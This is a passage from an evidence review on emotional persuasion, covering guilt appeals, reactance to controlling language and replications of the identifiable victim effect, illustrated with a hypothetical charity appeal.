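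When the salesperson's ulterior motive was obvious, both the busy shoppers and the onlookers used their persuasion knowledge. When it was less obvious, the shoppers judged the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did. Almost anyone can recognize the motive behind a compliment on a coat that the customer is still deciding whether to buy. A compliment after the customer has paid could be kindness or an attempt to bring the customer back, and only someone with attention to spare is likely to consider the second possibility.

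If the same is true of charity appeals, people should be less suspicious of a poster they pass on the way to a train than of a letter they read at home. Small and Verrochi's experiment with remembered numbers gives this prediction mixed support. The sad face lost its advantage among undistracted people who read about the child's illness, perhaps because they had time to ask why the charity had chosen a sad child. But among people with nothing to read, distraction reduced the sad face's advantage instead of increasing it as predicted.

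Stories may also make a persuader's intent less obvious. Fransen and colleagues report that people argue less with narratives for this reason, but that they may begin to argue when something in the narrative reveals the intent. Amina's story ends with the price of a child's treatment, so few readers could miss its purpose.

### Guilt advertisements

Guilt is a good test of the model because the tactic is familiar and many people dislike it. In a study published in 2005, June Cotte, Robin Coulter and Melissa Moore examined how credible, meaning truthful and believable, people found guilt advertisements and whether they thought the advertiser was trying to manipulate them.

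In one study, people who found an advertisement credible and not overtly manipulative felt guilty, as the advertiser intended, and had favourable attitudes. Those who found it hard to believe and thought the advertiser was trying to manipulate them did not feel guilty, and they disliked both the advertisement and its sponsor. Lwin and Phau (2008) note in *Guilt Appeals in Advertising* that the more credible people found an advertisement, the less manipulative they thought it was. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from suspicion and how much from disbelief.

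Guilt advertisements seem to fail differently from the sad faces that Kang and her colleagues studied. The sad faces still aroused sympathy, whereas people who are suspicious of a guilt advertisement may never feel guilty. A charity could find out which problem it has by measuring both what viewers feel and how suspicious they are.

#### One advertisement, two readers

Suppose the charity prints this under Amina's photograph: "Last month you probably spent forty dollars on things you have already forgotten. Amina's mother had nothing left to spend on food. Forty dollars pays for one child's treatment."

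A trusting reader knows the charity and believes it runs the clinic. She reads the first sentence as a fair reminder, thinks of a lunch she didn't enjoy, and feels slightly ashamed. The sentence about Amina's mother makes her more ashamed by showing her what the same money would mean to someone else. She sees the price of treatment as useful information because it offers her a way to put things right, and she thinks well of the charity for telling her.

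A suspicious reader pauses at the first sentence. The charity knows nothing about his spending, so he concludes that it raised the subject to make him feel guilty. He reads the rest with the same suspicion, supposing that someone went through many photographs to find this one and that the first sentence mentions forty dollars only to match the price at the end. The other reader felt ashamed, but he is annoyed and thinks less of the charity, even though every statement about Amina may be true. He might still give, since his opinion of the letter does not change the child's need.

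The two readers differ in what they know about the agent and in how alert they are to tactics. A survey on charity guilt appeals, *Guilt appeals* (Hibbert, Smith and colleagues, 2007), suggests that both matter. People felt less guilt if they thought the advertisement manipulative or were sceptical of advertising tactics in general, and more if they liked the charity and believed good things about it. People who felt more guilt tended to have a stronger intention to donate. But perceived manipulation also had a direct positive relationship with the intention to donate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that suspicion simply turns donors away.

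Someone who feels no guilt may decide only afterwards that the advertisement was manipulative, and the survey cannot show which came first. According to the International Centre for Behavioural Business Research's *Guilt Appeal and Charitable Giving*, the people surveyed had given to charity before, so they may have been more forgiving than the general public.

*Conceptualising Guilt Appeals in Advertising* (Lwin, 2013) reports that people's inferences of manipulative intent consistently mediated the relationships between guilt and other responses across nine studies of luxury products. However, mediation analysis alone usually can't establish that these inferences caused the responses.

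The kind of guilt may matter too. Lwin and Phau distinguish guilt about something one has done, something one might do, and being better off than other people. Citing Godek and LaBarge (2006), they report that appeals to guilt about past behaviour lead people to question every detail of the advertisement and to infer more manipulation. Charities mostly appeal to guilt about being better off. The first sentence of the charity's new advertisement, however, brings up the reader's past behaviour, and the suspicious reader stopped there.

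An intense appeal may have a similar effect. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a study in which British viewers became suspicious of advertisers whose videos made a strong guilt appeal.

### What the pooled studies show

In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi pool much of the research on persuasion knowledge and report that most results fit Friestad and Wright's model. When people use their persuasion knowledge, they cope more actively and judge what marketers do less favourably. The findings vary considerably, however. They come from research on many kinds of marketing, so they support the general model better than they support any claim about sad photographs or guilt.

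Studies of sponsorship labels better isolate the effect of noticing a tactic. People who see a label such as "paid advertisement" learn that the content is meant to persuade them, while the rest of the content stays the same. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that these labels raised persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered credibility and attitudes toward the brand. But readers also learn from the label that somebody paid for the content, which is a good reason to trust it less whether or not they feel manipulated.

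If people learn about tactics by encountering them, those who see more advertising should know more about them. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, tested this with 162 data sets from 140 papers. Persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a point, then fell.

The rise makes sense because every advertisement gives people some practice. The fall is more surprising, but people surrounded by advertising may have too little attention left to examine each message. That would fit Campbell and Kirmani's findings about busy shoppers. However, nobody randomly assigned people to live with more or less advertising, so the curve may reflect other differences between the studies.

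Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, conclude that researchers have been better at demonstrating effects than at explaining them. They suggest borrowing from dual-processing theories, which separate quick, automatic judgments from slow, deliberate ones. They also want researchers to study content marketing as well as traditional advertising. In content marketing, a company publishes articles or videos that people may not recognise as persuasion.

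That extension would change the model a good deal. Friestad and Wright assumed that people have to recognise a persuasion attempt before they can cope with it. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Isaac and Calder argue that people may respond to a hidden attempt through unconscious associations or broad beliefs about the media. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because resistance without any sign of noticing would no longer be evidence against it.

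Researchers also have no standard way to measure persuasion knowledge, Nielsen and colleagues report. Some measure what a person has learned about tactics over a lifetime, and others measure whether a particular message has just made the person think about tactics. These measures can give different results because someone who knows a lot about advertising can still watch a sad commercial without thinking about its tactics.

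### Knowing a tactic without condemning it

The main objection to this view is that people often recognise a tactic and approve of it. Kellogg Insight (2017) describes research in which customers found some marketing tactics inherently manipulative but others legitimate and informative. Customers tend to accept it when an advertiser cites a high rating from *Consumer Reports*, even though the advertiser is plainly trying to sell something. They are more wary of being told that a sale price will end soon.

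People probably disagree about emotional tactics in the same way. Mourners know that a eulogy is meant to move them, and they would be disappointed if it did not. Many donors know that charities choose emotional photographs and may think that a charity for sick children should use them.

Defenders of the model can reply that Friestad and Wright never claimed that recognizing a tactic is enough to make people resist it. Kirmani and Zhu describe persuasion knowledge as including beliefs about which tactics are appropriate in which situations, and a person who thinks a tactic is appropriate may go along with it. Campbell's concept of manipulative intent already includes a judgment that the tactic is unfair. So the defensible claim is that people resist an emotional tactic when they both notice it and think it is unfair.

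This reply answers the objection, but it requires researchers to predict which tactics people will think unfair before seeing how a message performs. Otherwise, like defenders of fit, they can explain away any failure by saying that the audience must have disapproved. One way to make that prediction is to use Campbell's idea of a balance between investments and benefits.

Researchers can also have a separate group judge the tactic in advance, as Kirmani and Zhu did with their camera claims. On their seven-point scale of manipulativeness, the claim based on the company's own study averaged 5.33, and the one based on an independent study averaged 4.30, still slightly above the midpoint. People evidently bring some suspicion to any advertisement, so a researcher needs to know how much a particular tactic adds.

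The charity could show its drafts to a few dozen people who will not receive the letter and ask them what they think each sentence is for and whether they consider that fair. If they say that Amina's story is there to make them sad and see nothing wrong with that, suspicion of the tactic should not reduce donations much. If the letter then does badly, there is probably another reason.

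## The view that people resist pressure rather than emotion

A reader might trust the charity, see nothing unfair in its use of Amina's story, and still bristle at "You must not look away." The sentence is an order, though not a deceptive one, and some psychologists think people resist orders more than feelings or tricks. If they are right, the charity can tell a very sad story as long as it leaves readers free to decide how to respond.

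### From a freedom to its restoration

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed this explanation, reactance theory, in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes the process in four steps: a freedom, a threat to it, reactance, and an attempt to restore the freedom.

People have a freedom in Brehm's sense only if they know about it and think they can act on it. A student who reads a poster ordering her to stop binge drinking has such a freedom if she believes that how much she drinks is up to her. The same poster should not provoke a student who cannot drink for medical reasons, because he has no such freedom to lose.

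The order threatens her freedom. A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise, so every attempt to persuade is a threat to some extent. An order is a more obvious threat than a suggestion. The threat arouses reactance, and the more she values the freedom, the stronger her reactance should be.

She then tries to restore the freedom. She can do so directly by drinking more, which would be a boomerang. Indirectly, she can, for instance, spend time with people who binge drink, decide that binge drinking is not a serious problem, or think less of whoever made the poster. Similarly, a donor who resents the charity's order might throw the letter away, decide that the charity is arrogant, or give the forty dollars to another charity.

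People may resist pressure to change their own habits more than pressure to support public policies. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes a German experiment by Laura Bilfinger and colleagues (2026) that compared appeals to change personal behaviour, such as taking the bus, with appeals to support climate policies. The personal appeals felt more threatening. They also lowered people's opinion of the senders' expertise, integrity and benevolence, whether the senders were scientists or activists.

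### How researchers learned to measure it

For decades, researchers could not measure reactance directly, as Jack Brehm and Sharon Brehm wrote in 1981, so they inferred it from the behaviour it was supposed to cause. Reynolds-Tylus notes that researchers too often cited reactance whenever an appeal failed or boomeranged. This practice made the theory nearly impossible to disprove and could hide other causes, such as the thoughts of danger that may explain Nyhan and colleagues' measles result.

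In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four accounts of reactance. They ran two experiments, one about flossing and one about student drinking, and varied how strongly a message threatened people's freedom. Reactance could consist only of anger, only of arguments against the message, of both working separately, or of both so closely mixed that researchers could not separate their effects. The mixed account fitted the data best, and most later studies have found the same.

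In their method, participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, and write down what they were thinking as they read it. Coders divide this text into single thoughts, remove any that express feelings or have nothing to do with the message, and count the negative ones that remain. For example, *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) counted "I do not let anyone tell me how to travel" as a negative thought about an advertisement for public transport.

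Bad grammar or an ugly font can also annoy people, so researchers usually measure perceived threat to freedom as well. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* gives the four standard statements. Participants rate how much they agree that the message threatened their freedom to choose, tried to decide for them, tried to pressure them, and tried to manipulate them.

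The statement about manipulation in the threat measure is very close to inferred manipulative intent, so a high score may partly reflect suspicion. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* defines reactance as negative feeling due to perceived manipulation. Researchers could separate pressure from suspicion by giving people the same order from a sender who gains nothing if they obey. Suspicion should then fall while the pressure stays the same.

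### What controlling words do

Two recent meta-analyses pool the experiments on controlling language. *Words that trigger* (Rong Ma, Zexin Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. Its results generally support the expected sequence, in which controlling language makes people feel that their freedom is threatened, this feeling goes with more reactance, and reactance goes with less persuasion. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes the last link as consistent but relatively weak.

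The controlling messages used words such as "must" and "have to", exclamation marks, sweeping claims, and statements that the reader had no choice. The milder ones used words such as "could" and "consider". Messages with more of the controlling features did not provoke stronger reactions, and many experiments changed several features at once, so nobody can yet say which words provoke the strongest reactions. The results also varied widely between studies, partly with participants' age and gender.

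Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and found these average correlations:

| Relationship | r |
|---|---|
| Controlling language with anger | .21 |
| Controlling language with negative thoughts | .17 |
| Controlling language with reactance overall | .20 |
| Gain or loss framing with reactance overall | −.02 |
| Anger with persuasion | −.23 |
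| Negative thoughts with persuasion | −.18 |

Experimenters randomise the wording of a message but not the anger people feel, so the link between anger and persuasion is weaker evidence of a cause than the link between wording and persuasion. For example, a parent's existing distrust of vaccines may lead them both to resent a message about vaccines and to remain unpersuaded.

Even if anger reduces persuasion, the anger that controlling language provokes may reduce it only slightly. Multiplying the correlation between controlling language and anger by the correlation between anger and persuasion gives about −.05. In the even-split picture, that means 47.5 people in 100 agree instead of 52.5. This is only a rough guide, since controlling language could also reduce persuasion in other ways.

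*Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University news article about the research, overstates the findings when it says that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what the sender asks. The correlations show only that angrier people agreed less. The article also reports that controlling language provoked more reactance in text than in formats such as video, and more when it concerned habitual behaviour.

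A large experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that people can resent an order without changing their plans. In *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants from 89 countries read a controlling message, a message that respected their choice, or no message. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* reports that people felt less defiant after the message that respected their choice than after the controlling one. But neither message changed how much they intended to distance themselves from others. They were already seeing many messages about distancing in 2020, so one more may have made little difference.

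Experiments may also exaggerate how much campaigns would gain by softening their wording, because some use harsher language than most campaigns would. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* makes this criticism of an earlier message about organ donation that began "Stop the denial!" and then described what a reasonable person would do.

### Emotional without being controlling

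If pressure is the problem, a sender can remove it and keep the emotion. Suppose a clinic wants to warn parents about measles and opens its leaflet like this:

"Measles can inflame a child's lungs or brain, and some children die of it."

It could end the leaflet in either of these ways:

- "You must have your child vaccinated now. No reasonable parent could refuse!"
- "Please consider having your child vaccinated soon. The choice is yours."

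Both versions contain the same frightening sentence. Reactance theory predicts that the second ending will provoke less resistance, although its request is also less urgent.

Research on framing offers some support for separating fear from pressure. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of doing something, such as healthier skin from wearing sunscreen, and a loss-framed message describes the harm from not doing it. Researchers expected loss frames to provoke more reactance because they arouse more fear and often use more controlling words. Individual studies have disagreed. Reynolds-Tylus reports that in research on organ donation, one team found more reactance to loss frames and another found a greater sense of threat from gain frames. In Li and Shi's analysis, the average difference in reactance between the two frames was practically zero, so the extra fear in a loss frame does not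 seem to provoke reactance by itself. But only six studies measured each part of reactance, and changing the frame may alter fear too little to show the effect of a very frightening message.

To separate the effects of fear and pressure, the clinic would need four leaflets, each combining a frightening or plain opening with a controlling or mild ending. A 2015 study by Xu came close to this design, using announcements against drunk driving and smoking that varied in how controlling they were and in how dramatic, exciting and novel they were. Reynolds-Tylus reports that people rated the dramatic, less controlling announcements as most effective, and that the dramatic, controlling ones made them angriest. Dramatic content therefore seems to help when the sender leaves people a choice, but to worsen the reaction to pressure when the sender does not. However, Xu measured only the anger component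 of reactance, and a dramatic announcement may not be especially emotional.

Telling people they are free to choose does not always help. One experiment found that a closing note such as "The choice is yours" made a message about exercise feel less threatening. Another found that a similar note helped only when the message was strongly controlling. A third found no benefit in radio advertisements for organ donation, where the note was under ten words instead of more than fifty. A four-word note at the end of the clinic's message therefore probably won't help much. Giving people a real choice may work better. In a study of skin cancer prevention, students felt less threatened when a message offered two ways to protect themselves instead of one.

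In two studies of anti-smoking announcements, one of which also covered drunk driving, Shen found that people who felt more empathy reported less reactance and found the announcements more persuasive. But people may empathise more easily when they already agree with a message. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that warnings with pictures provoked stronger emotional reactions than text alone and increased smokers' intentions to quit. However, Bünzli and colleagues cite studies that link gruesome pictures of smoking's effects with anger and a sense of threatened freedom. Pictures may annoy some smokers but still persuade more people than text does on average.

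### When the emotional content provokes reactance

Several studies have found reactance to the emotional content of a message as well as to its wording. *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* (Alhabash, Dong and colleagues, 2022) discusses research by Dillard, Kim and Li on fear messages about sugary drinks. The experiment tested material from New York City's 2012 campaign on 618 residents. The warnings provoked reactance, particularly among political conservatives, people who had seen the messages before and people who already consumed sugary drinks. The drinkers' reaction fits the theory, since they had a habit to protect.

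The warnings still improved attitudes overall, and Dillard and his colleagues estimated that the effect would have been 17% larger without reactance. But support for policies to restrict the drinks fell. The researchers attributed this to processes other than reactance, though a reactance theorist might have expected that people were defending their freedom to buy soda.

That fall in support may not be typical. *Spillover effects of anti-sugar-sweetened beverage messages* (Dillard, Cruz and Shen, 2023) reports a larger study, with 2,347 people and 139 messages for and against sugary drinks. The messages against sugary drinks increased people's intention to vote for restrictive policies. Those messages persuaded 37% to 57% of their audience and backfired with 16% to 20%. Some of the backfiring may be due to chance, because people's answers often shift a little when researchers ask the same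 question again.

In their own experiment, Alhabash and colleagues compared frightening and humorous announcements about buying medicines through social media. The frightening ones made people angrier and seemed more threatening to their freedom. The experiment compared fear only with humour, so the humour may have reduced reactance rather than the fear increasing it.

#### Angry faces with the same words

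A Swiss study by Bünzli and colleagues gives a clearer test because it compared advertisements that differed only in their pictures. The advertisements asked people to reduce their carbon emissions by changing how they travel. In the first experiment, 240 Swiss residents rated the threat to their freedom on a five-point scale. The average was 2.62 when the advertisement showed a man with an angry face and 2.07 when it showed the same man looking happy.

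Each participant in this experiment saw both angry and happy faces and might have guessed its purpose. In the second experiment, 259 people from German-speaking countries each saw only one kind, and the difference was slightly larger, at 0.66 points. People who felt more threatened reported more reactance, and those who reported more reactance thought the advertisements were less effective. The study did not test whether anyone drove less.

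Bünzli and colleagues interpret this as resistance to pressure rather than emotion, because an angry face signals that the viewer is an obstacle, whereas a happy face signals acceptance. Another comparison supports their interpretation. Photographing someone from below, so that they loomed over the viewer, also made an advertisement more threatening, by 0.25 points in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second. The two photographs were taken at the same moment and differed only in angle, so the person's expression cannot explain the difference.

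The result for angry faces is uncertain for two reasons. The experiments had no neutral face, so the difference may have arisen because the happy face made people feel less threatened than usual. The scale also asked whether people saw the image as an attempt to manipulate them, so some of the difference could be suspicion. In any case, the results concern anger directed at the viewer. A sad photograph of Amina shows no such anger, and the study did not test sad faces.

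#### A joke that annoyed people

If researchers can call any emotional content that provokes reactance pressure, the theory becomes as hard to disprove as the claim that emotion has to fit, so it is important to measure the threat to freedom separately. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) measured it in 190 Americans who had not completed a course of COVID-19 vaccination.

Participants read a post that appeared to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some versions said "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" and others said "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." On a seven-point scale, participants rated the threat to their freedom at an average of 3.97 after the order and 3.09 after the request. Half of the versions also included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child didn't need to worry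 about what was in the vaccine.

People who found the post funnier reported less reactance. But the joke also increased reactance in a way that neither its funniness nor the threat to freedom explained, and this increase was nearly twice as large as the reduction from finding it funny. The researchers suspect that the joke seemed flippant and disrespectful to people with doubts about the vaccine. If so, it provoked anger and negative thoughts without making them feel any less free. The sample was small and the estimate depends on a mediation analysis, but the result counts against the idea that people resist only pressure.

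### A possible boomerang among the people a campaign most wants to reach

Reactance is a serious risk for campaigns against terrorism, because the people they most want to persuade may hold their views firmly. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) tested anti-ISIS messages on 886 American Muslims from an online panel. They expected the messages to provoke reactance in people with a high need for closure, a strong desire for firm answers and a dislike of uncertainty. Earlier research had linked this trait with a greater risk of radicalisation.

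Each participant read one of nine messages or an unrelated text about political systems. Each message paired one of three sources (the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector) with one of three arguments. The social argument described civilians' suffering, including the killing of women and children. The political argument was that Islamist groups lie to recruits and exploit their loneliness. The religious argument quoted a Quranic verse against killing. All nine messages ended by calling ISIS's violence unacceptable.

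Overall, the messages slightly reduced support for ISIS. The most successful was the political argument from a defector, which lowered support by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale compared with the unrelated text. But for five of the nine messages (all three religious messages and the social arguments from the imam and the defector), the effect depended on need for closure. People with a higher need for closure tended to support ISIS more after reading these messages, a pattern that did not appear among people who had read the unrelated text.

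Bélanger and colleagues call these results boomerangs, but their analysis does not establish that. The same pattern could arise if a message reduced support among people with a low need for closure and had no effect on the rest. They do not report the test that would show a boomerang, which is a comparison, among people with a high need for closure, between those who read a message and those who read the unrelated text.

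The researchers also did not measure anger, negative thoughts or perceived threat to freedom, so the study cannot show that reactance caused the pattern. Emotional content does not explain it well either. The pattern appeared with all three religious messages, which described no victims, but not with the political attack on ISIS, whichever source it came from.

The sample also differed from the people such campaigns try to reach, as about half had a postgraduate degree. Bélanger and colleagues used two short questions, about liking structure and disliking unpredictability, as a proxy for the risk of radicalisation. They advise governments to stop using counter-narratives against violent extremism, but elsewhere in the paper they advise using them only after careful consideration. Their evidence supports the second recommendation better than the first.

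## Does one person's story persuade more than statistics?

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people react differently to individual lives than to statistical lives. If he was right, the charity should print Amina's story rather than the figure of 4,000 malnourished children. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) ran the best-known test of that choice in *Sympathy and callousness*, using real money and the story of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali.

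### Rokia and the statistics

In the first of four experiments, the researchers approached 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania and paid each of them five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, described her as desperately poor and at risk of starvation, and promised that any donation would go to her. Others gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

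People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for people who read the statistics. The reported standard deviations imply an r of about .4, four times the typical effect of changing how a message is written. But only about 30 people read each letter on its own.

The remaining participants first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. After the lesson, Rokia's letter raised $1.36 and the statistics raised $1.26. Learning about the bias made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. They did not give significantly more to the victims described by statistics.

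Participants might have read "more strongly" as a hint that people give too much to individuals. To check this, Small and colleagues taught 99 other people either that people react more to individuals or that they react less to statistics. The wording made no significant difference to gifts, which averaged between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups.

In the third experiment, which had 159 participants, Rokia's story alone raised an average of $2.38, the statistics alone raised $1.14, and the two together raised $1.43. A charity that adds statistics to one person's story might therefore raise less money.

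In the last experiment, 165 people answered some questions before they saw a letter. Some did arithmetic, and others described their feelings, for instance about the word "baby". This table shows the average gifts in the first and last experiments:

| What people did before reading the letter | Gift after Rokia's story | Gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the letter | $2.83 | $1.17 |
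| Read the lesson about individuals and statistics | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Described their feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Small and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing quick emotional reactions from deliberate thinking. People give to a specific child because the child quickly arouses their sympathy. Deliberate thinking makes them rely less on that sympathy but doesn't create sympathy for people described only by statistics, so total giving falls.

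The two-systems explanation accounts for both experiments, while persuasion knowledge could explain only the first. The lesson in that experiment told people, in effect, why a charity would show them one child, and some may have resisted the tactic once they knew about it. But the arithmetic problems taught people nothing about fundraising, and those who did them also gave little to Rokia.

The evidence that sympathy caused the giving is weaker. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But feelings and donations were more closely correlated among people who read Rokia's letter without the lesson (.55) than in the other groups (.33 to .39). The last experiment also lacked a group that answered no questions, so it cannot show whether doing arithmetic lowered gifts to Rokia or thinking about feelings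 raised them.

### Is it the person or the information?

Unlike the statistical letter, Rokia's had a photograph, gave more detail about one life, and promised that a gift would improve that life. The statistical letter reported a 42 percent drop in Zambian maize production. A reader could prefer Rokia's letter because it made clear what five dollars would do.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of describing one. In a laboratory game, some participants lost money the experimenters had given them, and those who kept theirs could share it. They gave more when a draw had already determined the recipient than when the draw was still to come. The researchers then asked people to help Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had selected the family,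 and others that it would select one. People gave more when the charity had already chosen the family, even though neither group learned anything about it.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (2005), Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked whether the number of victims matters too. They had 247 students in Israel read about either one sick child or eight whose lives depended on an expensive drug. The sum needed was 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, in both cases. Some students saw no identifying details, and others saw ages, names and photographs.

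Students said they would give an average of 47 shekels to help one child when they had no details about the child, and 84 when they had all of them. For eight children, the details made almost no difference (44 shekels without them, 43 with them). Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying victims increases giving mainly when there is a single victim, because people form a coherent impression of one person more easily than of a group. However, students who learned only the single child's age offered an average of 26 shekels, less than those who were given no details.

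A second experiment with 112 students, again with hypothetical gifts, produced a similar pattern. Students felt most distressed by the single identified child, and those who felt more distress offered more. Their ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ between the versions and did not predict how much they offered. This result does not fit well with Small and colleagues' explanation, which centres on sympathy.

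In the third experiment, which used real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. The experiment included no unidentified child for comparison, so it shows that students gave more to one child than to a group, but not whether the name and photograph made the difference.

### The replications

These studies made the identifiable victim effect look secure for about a decade. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average effect of only r = .05 (95% confidence interval .003 to .10). An experiment would need about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, whereas the original comparison by Small and colleagues had about 60.

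The average effect was higher for a single identified victim (.10) than for an identified group (−.09), as Kogut and Ritov would expect. Published studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers and journals leave out disappointing results, but Lee and Feeley checked for this and saw little cause for concern.

Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman later reanalysed the same results with methods that estimate and correct for such publication bias. They found moderate evidence of bias, and their corrected average effect was r = .002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The largest studies showed almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and an r of .004.

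Maier and his colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment with Rokia, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt and records it as failed. The estimated effect of identifying the victim, measured as partial eta squared, was .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in donations that the type of victim explains, so even the upper end of the interval amounts to about 0.3%.

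FORRT's entry on *The "identified victim" effect* lists another failed replication, by Rajarshi Majumder and colleagues (2024). They repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, keeping 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. People offered about as much to one child as to eight, and felt about as distressed, whether or not they saw names and photographs.

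#### Do the failures count against the original studies?

The replications differed from the original studies in ways that may have affected the results. In Small and colleagues' study, people donated cash they had just earned, whereas participants in both replications only imagined giving. Imagined giving costs nothing, so a weak sad story and a strong one might both produce a generous answer. Majumder and colleagues' replication also capped donations at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov had let students name any amount. The average offer in the replication was about $3, and more than a third of those who read about identified American children offered the maximum.

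This is a reasonable objection to Maier and his colleagues' replication. It is a weaker objection to Majumder and colleagues' replication, because the experiment they repeated had also used hypothetical gifts. Their participants also offered 0.24 standard deviations less when the children had Russian names and nationality than when they were American, so the same scale should have detected an identified victim effect of similar size.

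The use of online samples is a weaker objection. Americans who take surveys for money differ from students in Pennsylvania or Jerusalem, and they may be tired of sad stories. But charities write to the general public, so an effect found only among students would be of little use to them.

Field experiments should show whether the identifiable victim effect holds when people give real money, and most of the evidence is unfavorable. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues of findings that other researchers have retested. The effect did not replicate in field experiments or in a registered report, a type of study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Findings on face-to-face requests and matched donations did replicate. Lee and Feeley found a larger average effect in studies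 that measured actual gifts (.08) than in their whole collection, but that figure comes from the same literature in which Maier and colleagues found publication bias.

*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combines 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies, does list an emphasis on individual beneficiaries among the approaches with the most robust evidence. But a review of reviews carries over the publication bias of the underlying studies, and Bekkers and colleagues warn that such pooling probably overstates effects, so the replications deserve more weight. On present evidence, the charity should expect little difference on average between Amina's story and the plain facts, and a difference as large as the one for Rokia would be surprising.

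#### When donors can compare

Donors usually see one appeal at a time, but on a website they may see several at once. Comparing appeals makes some things easier to judge. For example, people can easily see that a project helping three patients helps more than a project helping one, even though few of them know whether three is a lot for one project.

In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021), participants judged medical projects for identified and unidentified patients. Some saw one project, and others saw two side by side or had to choose between them. This design separates two claims that people often confuse, that people favour three identified patients over three unidentified ones and that they favour one identified patient over three unidentified ones. Across ten studies of this and other influences on helping, with 9,187 participants, Erlandsson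 found that people did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more unidentified ones.

Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found a related pattern on GoFundMe, where people browse many fundraising campaigns side by side. Campaigns that seemed to help more victims raised more money, after controlling for category and description. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because campaigns can differ in other ways, but it does not suggest that large numbers of victims put donors off.

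Czech (2026) reports research suggesting that appeals to abstract principles could do better than concrete stories among donors who place little value on loyalty. Switching to evidence of what a charity achieves is not a reliable alternative. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) found that people give more to charities they think are effective (r = .42), but giving barely changed when experimenters varied the information about effectiveness (r = .03, 95% CI −.10 to .17).

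According to Lake, one technique that focuses on an individual, "unit asking", did hold up when retested. A fundraiser asks donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help. For example, a charity could ask, "What would you give to treat one child like Amina?" before mentioning the other 4,000.

### Vivid information and belief

People also use stories to change what others think is true. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that vivid information, which is concrete, emotional and easy to picture, influences judgments more than dull information. It might hold people's attention, make them think about it more, or be easier to recall later.

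Experiments have had trouble confirming that one person's story persuades more than statistics. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research and found little evidence that vivid information is generally more persuasive. People sometimes remembered vivid material better without being more persuaded by it. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, concluded that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but can make them either more or less favourable. Not all later writers have accepted these conclusions. *Beyond the obvious* cites studies in which vivid information disproportionately influenced people's decisions.

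Kisielius and Sternthal tried to explain the mixed results with their availability-valence hypothesis. They proposed that vivid wording brings more information to mind, and that the effect on attitudes depends on whether that information is favourable. A vivid description of a clinic might remind one reader of a kind nurse and another of a relative who died there. If the two reactions cancel out, a researcher who looks only at the average will find no effect.

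The mother's measles story in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment may be a case in which most of what came to mind was unfavourable.

Vividness may more reliably affect how personal a risk seems. Kogut and Ritov describe an experiment by Diederik Stapel and Aart Velthuijsen in which people read newspaper reports of a car accident. Those who read a vivid, concrete report judged their own risk of an accident to be higher than those who read a less vivid version of the same information did. However, Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in many of his studies, so this result needs independent confirmation.

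### When anecdotes outweigh statistics

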